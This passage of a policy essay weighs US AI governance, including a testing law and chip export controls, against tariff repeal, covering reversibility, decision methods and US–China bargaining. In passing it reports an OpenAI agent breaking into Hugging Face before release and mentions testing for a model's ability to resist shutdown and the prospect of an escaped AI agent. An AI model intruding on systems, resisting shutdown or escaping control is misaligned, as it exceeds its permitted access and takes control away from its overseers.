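Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto reached the opposite conclusion in a 2024 paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by changing the assumption about how people learn. If they discover harms mainly by using AI, they learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. The case for speed is even stronger if adoption can be reversed. In the example above, a company that waited a year, learned nothing and then released the system would get 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 200, or 32 points, which is less than the 40 from releasing it today.

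A limited release can combine the two arguments. Suppose the company gives the system to 5% of users for a year and watches what happens. If the damage is proportional to the number of users, this trial is worth about 70 points, nearly as much as perfect testing. But if a single copy can do all the damage, the trial is worth only about 32 points, less than releasing the system to everyone at once. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face before the public had access to the model behind it, so limiting the number of users doesn't always keep the risk low.

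Whether Acemoglu and Lensman or Gans is right depends on the type of harm. People mostly discover biased hiring, bad medical advice and lost jobs after a system is in use, which favours releasing it and collecting incident reports. Testers can look for the ability to design a pathogen or resist a shutdown before anyone uses the system, and discovering such abilities through use could be disastrous. Package B covers both types of harm because it combines testing with incident reporting.

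Governments can easily change the course of a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and advised governments to prefer decisions they can easily correct rather than count on better forecasts.

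Kolt and colleagues add that the case for strong intervention can weaken as the evidence improves. Closing a border works best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The comparison holds only for AI harms that spread quickly and can't be contained later. For slower ones, such as the gradual loss of some kinds of job, a government can wait for data before acting.

### Reversing a tariff and reversing AI

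Option value favours extra care over whichever decision is harder to undo, so it matters how reversible tariffs and AI are.

| Decision | Who can reverse it | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Imposing the July 2026 duties | The Trade Representative, without a vote in Congress | Closed companies, relocated supply chains, foreign retaliation |
| Passing an AI testing law | Congress | Delayed products, a few dominant AI companies |
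| Offering an AI system from the developer's own computers | The developer, usually within hours | Harm already done, customers who relied on the system |
| Publishing a model that anyone can download | Nobody | Copies in many countries |

The US government has changed its tariffs often since January 2025, so they are easy to reverse in law. Their economic effects are harder to reverse, because a factory that closes in 2026 may not reopen when the tariff ends.

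AI rules can be as short-lived as tariff rates. Kolt and colleagues note that President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023 and Trump revoked it in January 2025. They expect the EU's AI Act to be difficult to amend as a whole, although officials can change some important parts more easily. A testing law passed by Congress would be harder to change than an executive order but easier than the AI Act as a whole. Even narrowly passed laws often last for decades, so it would be worth including an expiry date or compulsory review.

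AI deployment is the hardest to reverse, at least when developers publish their models or a system does lasting damage. If Congress delays the tariff repeal for a year, the country loses at most about 0.1% of GDP, or $29 billion, and Congress can stop further losses at any time. If it delays the testing law for a year, most likely nothing serious happens, but there is some chance of a harm that no later law can undo. A member who considers the two packages equally valuable should therefore start with the AI law. Preston Byrne could reply that losing the race to AGI would also be irreversible, and if that risk is real, option value supports speed as well as caution.

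### Hidden probabilities

A statistician might object that these methods only hide the probabilities, because someone has to choose which futures to include, and leaving one out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. The number of futures can also matter. Suppose an analyst splits "governance backfires" into two futures with the same payoffs, one in which a rival country takes the lead and one in which a few companies gain too much power. If the analyst treats all four futures as equally likely, the average payoff is 16 for AI governance first and 18.25 for the mix, so the mix becomes the better choice although nothing about the world has changed.

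This split doesn't change which policy maximin or minimax regret selects, because duplicates don't affect the worst case. Adding one extreme future can change the selection. Suppose the table gains a future in which AI governance prevents extinction and scores 10,000 points, while the mix scores 5,000 and economic policy 10. A government that uses minimax regret should then put AI governance first, even if that future has one chance in a trillion. Expected value would at least multiply the score by the future's probability. Avoiding probabilities therefore doesn't prevent fanaticism and can make it worse.

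In their pollution study, Lempert and colleagues made judgements about probability when they chose futures, though they didn't have to put a number on most of them. They generated 5,000 futures and discarded more than half because the population in 2050 seemed implausible, for example if there were more than 1.5 billion people in the North. When they looked for the best alternative strategy in the 51 futures where theirs failed, they assumed that all 51 were equally likely. The 72% of high-cost outcomes that the Inland Empire agency could eliminate is also a share of simulated cases, and the real chance of avoiding a high cost could be very different.

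As a partial answer, Lempert and colleagues recommend including doubtful futures, because an implausible future does less harm to the analysis than a missing one, and people can examine and remove it later if it turns out to be decisive. They also recommend testing whether the conclusion holds under different sets of probabilities. A strategy that does well in every future on a broad list does well whatever probabilities people assign to those futures.

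Testing policies against a list of possible futures works better for water supplies than for advanced AI, because the main disagreement about AI is over whether to take the most extreme futures seriously at all. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten won't accept the same list of futures as somebody who puts it at one in a million. They can still use the method to find out whether they disagree about the policy as well as the risk, provided that the analysts publish the futures they left out and let critics add their own.

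## Measures that are both trade policy and AI governance

In the invented payoff table, a government divides its effort between economic policy and AI governance, but some measures belong to both. When the US Commerce Department blocks a company from shipping AI chips to Shanghai, it restricts trade and influences who can build advanced AI. Trump and Xi have also discussed tariffs and AI at the same summits, so progress on one can depend on a concession on the other.

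### How chip export controls work

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending these chips to certain countries or customers. The US rules also cover chips made abroad, because the factories use American software and equipment.

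The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, rates chips by *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The first general US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips that had both high processing speed and fast data exchange with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and legally sold the modified chips to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to the modified chips, so Nvidia designed the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's processing performance but faster memory. The H20 is poor for training models but good for running existing ones.

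In January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office, the bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while most other countries would have been limited to roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covered the *weights* of some models, the numbers a model learns in training. Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would drop the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

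Trump has treated chips partly as something to bargain with. His administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December he said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance, if the government got 25%. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, in January 2026 he put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, exempted those meant for American data centres, and required chips bound for China to pass through the country for testing, so that exporters had to pay the tariff to sell them there. Sales to China of Blackwell chips, the next generation, are still banned, but Trump has suggested allowing them in two or three years, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at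 APEC*.

The newest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, deals mainly with renting chips. Chinese companies that can't import the best chips can pay a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore to run their models on such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. It also requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

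National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, counted across linked data centres. TechCrunch estimates this at about 750 H100s, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 chips of similar speed. A company renting computing power just under the threshold would need about five months to repeat that run, and far longer to train a larger model.

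The Commerce Department says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Limits on Malaysian furniture, for example, could then be used to enforce AI policy.

### Whether the controls slow China down

Chinese developers seem to be short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The think tank IFP estimates that computing rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's total AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Chinese companies would probably rent less abroad if they could buy the chips they wanted at home.

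But the shortage hasn't left Chinese AI far behind. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which brought freely downloadable models closer to the leading private ones.

Kimi K3 may show that companies are getting around the controls rather than that the controls don't work. Business Standard reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models with banned Blackwell chips. His claim is unconfirmed, but smuggling is common. CNAS, a Washington security think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. The effect of the controls is also hard to measure because Beijing protects Chinese chipmakers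 by discouraging its companies from buying some of the chips Washington allows, and because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls.

The renting estimates put a rough limit on what the November rule can achieve. If China's AI computing capacity doubles every year, losing a quarter of it sets the total back by about five months, and losing a third sets it back by seven. The real delay should be shorter, because the government can grant licences case by case, the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems such as those used by online shops, and companies may move some of the work to computers at home.

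The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. If a court ruled that the bureau needed such a law, the remote-access controls would have to compete with other AI bills for floor time in Congress.

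### Time for safety, or a faster race

Supporters argue that a country with a large lead has time to be careful. If American developers are seven months ahead, they can finish a thorough three-month safety test and still be first, but they can't if they are only two months ahead. Anthropic's decision to pause development only if it has a significant lead fits this argument.

However, extra months improve safety only if somebody uses them for that. The chip controls don't require American companies to test their models, and a company with a five-month lead may just try to extend it. Package B, the AI testing law, would require developers to spend some of that time on testing. The two measures are therefore worth more together than separately, and someone who values chip controls for safety has a reason to support the testing law too.

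Critics think export controls on chips make the race worse. The controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, after which Washington will have less to withhold. They may also weaken a restraint on war over Taiwan, since a country that can't buy TSMC's best chips loses less if fighting destroys the factories. Dale Copeland's theory that leaders become more willing to fight when they expect to lose access to foreign goods supports this concern. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposes strict controls for a different reason. He argues that selling more chips to China benefits the United States, though Nvidia would also earn a great deal from the sales.

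The controls could also make an AI agreement less likely. Suppose an agreement would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and strict controls lower the chance of reaching it from 30% to 20%. That effect raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, so the controls improve safety only if the extra time they provide lowers it by more than that. The extra time might do so if a testing law is in place, but without one the case for controls as a safety measure is weak. A government may still want them to slow a rival's military.

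### Tariffs on the inputs to AI

Tariffs affect AI mainly through the cost of data centres. American companies import most of their servers, largely from Mexico and Taiwan, along with much of the electrical and cooling equipment. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, including $6 billion for imported servers and $1 billion for other imported equipment. A 12.5% duty on all these imports would add $875 million to the cost, or almost 9%. If servers were exempt, the duty would add $125 million, or just over 1%.

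The government has mostly exempted AI hardware from tariffs. Trump took computers and many chips out of his emergency tariffs nine days after announcing them in April 2025, and electronics still largely escape the newer duties. Monroe (2026), in *AI-related inputs drove U.S. businesses’ import growth in 2025*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, finds that AI-related goods largely drove the recent growth in the inputs American businesses import. She also finds that repeated tariff changes have not yet changed where businesses get their inputs. The exemptions are probably part of the reason, since importers who pay no duty have no tariff to avoid by switching suppliers. The finding therefore doesn't show that AI companies would ignore a tariff on servers, but it does suggest that package A, the tariff repeal, would hardly affect the speed of AI development, because the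 most important inputs already face little or no duty.

If the exemptions ended, companies could avoid the duties by building data centres abroad, since US tariffs apply only to goods that enter the United States. The November rule might also influence where they build, because a Malaysian company now needs a licence to import advanced chips, while an American company building in Malaysia can avoid that requirement by filing reports. A tariff on servers could therefore push American data centres into countries where Washington worries that chips will be diverted. A testing law could still cover the developers, but inspectors can enter a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia.

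### One negotiation about two subjects

Biden's chip controls were an AI policy that caused a trade dispute. In December 2024, China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers need these minerals, and China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea that settled part of the dispute, and China suspended the ban. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) also lists a Chinese promise to end retaliation against American chipmakers.

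At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, the US and Chinese leaders set up a Board of Trade to manage commerce in non-sensitive goods. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but doesn't mention AI, although Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with making talks on AI more practical. CSIS judged in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing wanted to prevent both new tariffs and new export controls.

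The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reports that the September summit in Washington produced a package of tariff cuts, a two-month extension of the trade truce and a dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the dialogue, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The quoted passages don't require anyone to test or restrain a model.

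On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Less than a week later, Washington announced its rule on rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Bessent's department was therefore promoting AI cooperation with China while writing a rule that China strongly opposed. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly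 opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

The talks went ahead despite the rule, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day it took effect. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the two leaders also agreed on basic AI safeguards. BigGo is a news aggregator, and the White House had not published its own account when NDTV reported on the meeting, so the claim needs confirmation.

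Trade disputes then put the truce under pressure. On November 24, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban to January 27, 2027. The next day the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, and China reserved the right to respond, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), from a German investor site, relays reports that China will require licences to export certain robots from December 29, and that controls on some AI products will follow. The leaders plan to meet again in Miami on December 14 and 15, less than four weeks before the truce expires on January 10.

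Earlier disputes suggest that talks on safety can easily be interrupted. China suspended climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and suspended arms-control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. But the first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, the same day that Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips. A trade dispute needn't stop a meeting, though it may take up much of the time. The Chinese delegation used part of the Geneva meeting to complain about American restrictions on AI.

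The obstruction can also come from the US government. According to HeadTopics, Trump reportedly put off tougher chip limits before going to Shenzhen and told reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". A government that wants to sell soybeans to China has a reason to avoid tightening chip limits, regardless of how the chips are used.

Linking trade and AI can nevertheless make an AI agreement possible. Suppose, with invented scores, that sharing the results of safety tests is worth +4 to the United States and −1 to China, because it reveals something about Chinese models. A tariff cut is worth −1 to the United States and +3 to China. China would refuse the first deal on its own, and the United States would refuse the second. Together they are worth +3 to the United States and +2 to China, so both should accept. But if a new chip rule means China's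 leaders would lose face by signing anything, and that loss is worth −3, the combined deal is worth −1 to them and the AI agreement fails because of the chip dispute.

This is a reason to keep the incident channel out of the bargaining. Both countries would want to know about an escaped AI agent whatever their tariffs, so neither needs a trade concession to make the channel worthwhile. Even a separate channel might fail when relations are worst. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

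### Competition for attention

The midterm exit polls suggest that voters can care about both subjects. Two-thirds said tariffs had hurt the economy and more than half gave AI and data centres heavy weight, so at least one in six must have done both if the figures cover the same voters. Neither question covered what voters would give up. Similarly, Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development, but it asked them to choose between safety and speed, not between safety rules and lower prices.

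During the COVID-19 pandemic, Matthew Sisco and his colleagues tested whether people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear displaces an old one. They found that people who worried more about the virus did not worry less about climate change, but news coverage and Twitter posts about climate did fall. Hoes and Gilardi also found in experiments on AI that one worry didn't displace another. If AI and tariffs follow the same pattern, a tariff dispute won't make voters indifferent to AI, but it may reduce news coverage of AI on the day a committee votes.

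In Congress, tariff and AI bills compete mostly for floor time. Tariff bills usually go to the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee, while AI bills mostly go to the commerce and science committees, so both can have hearings on the same morning. But few bills of any kind become law. The 2023–24 Congress enacted 274 laws out of more than 19,000 bills and resolutions.

But party leaders sometimes block votes they have time to hold. In 2025, House leaders blocked votes on Trump's emergency tariffs by passing a rule under which the remaining days of the session didn't count towards the deadline for holding one. Party leaders may also oppose the eleven AI bills that were waiting for a House vote in September, in which case dropping a tariff bill wouldn't help those bills.

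Legislators can also include AI measures in larger bills. In 2025, a proposed ban on state AI laws was part of the main tax and spending bill until the Senate removed it by 99 votes to one. Package B could be attached to the annual defence bill, for example, and would then need much less floor time of its own.

### When the choice is real

A foundation with $1 million to spend has to choose between trade policy and AI governance, because a grant that pays a trade economist can't also pay an AI auditor. An adviser with one free hour and a party leader with one slot left before a recess face the same choice.

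Negotiators face the same kind of choice when they can offer a concession only once. Suppose Washington could drop the planned 20% tariff on Chinese goods in return for either more farm purchases or a serious exchange of AI test results. In May, China promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year through 2028, not counting soybeans. Most of that money isn't a gain to the United States, because farmers have costs and would have sold some of the crops elsewhere anyway. If the gain is a tenth of the sales, a similar promise lasting three years is worth about $5 billion. On the original assumptions, an AI agreement would be worth as much if it cut the chance of the century-long loss by about one in 57,000.

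That comparison favours asking for the AI agreement, but only if China would keep it. Inspectors can count soybeans at a port, but they can't easily tell whether a laboratory has shared all its test results. Countries can also fall short on promises that are easy to check. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that China will probably buy all the soybeans it promised for 2026, but that its other farm purchases are far below what it pledged.

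January 2027 will also test how much the same officials can handle. The new Congress takes office, the trade truce and the minerals suspension run out, the Trade Representative holds hearings on the proposed tariffs, and comments on the chip rule are due. Bessent is involved in the trade talks, the AI dialogue and the chip rule. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue will probably have to wait until he has time for it, even if nobody cancels it.

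Packages A and B themselves compete much less, and a president could approve both. The Trade Representative can end the July duties without a vote in Congress, while congressional committees work on the testing law. The lost tariff revenue would matter to the budget, but the testing law would cost only a tiny fraction of that sum.
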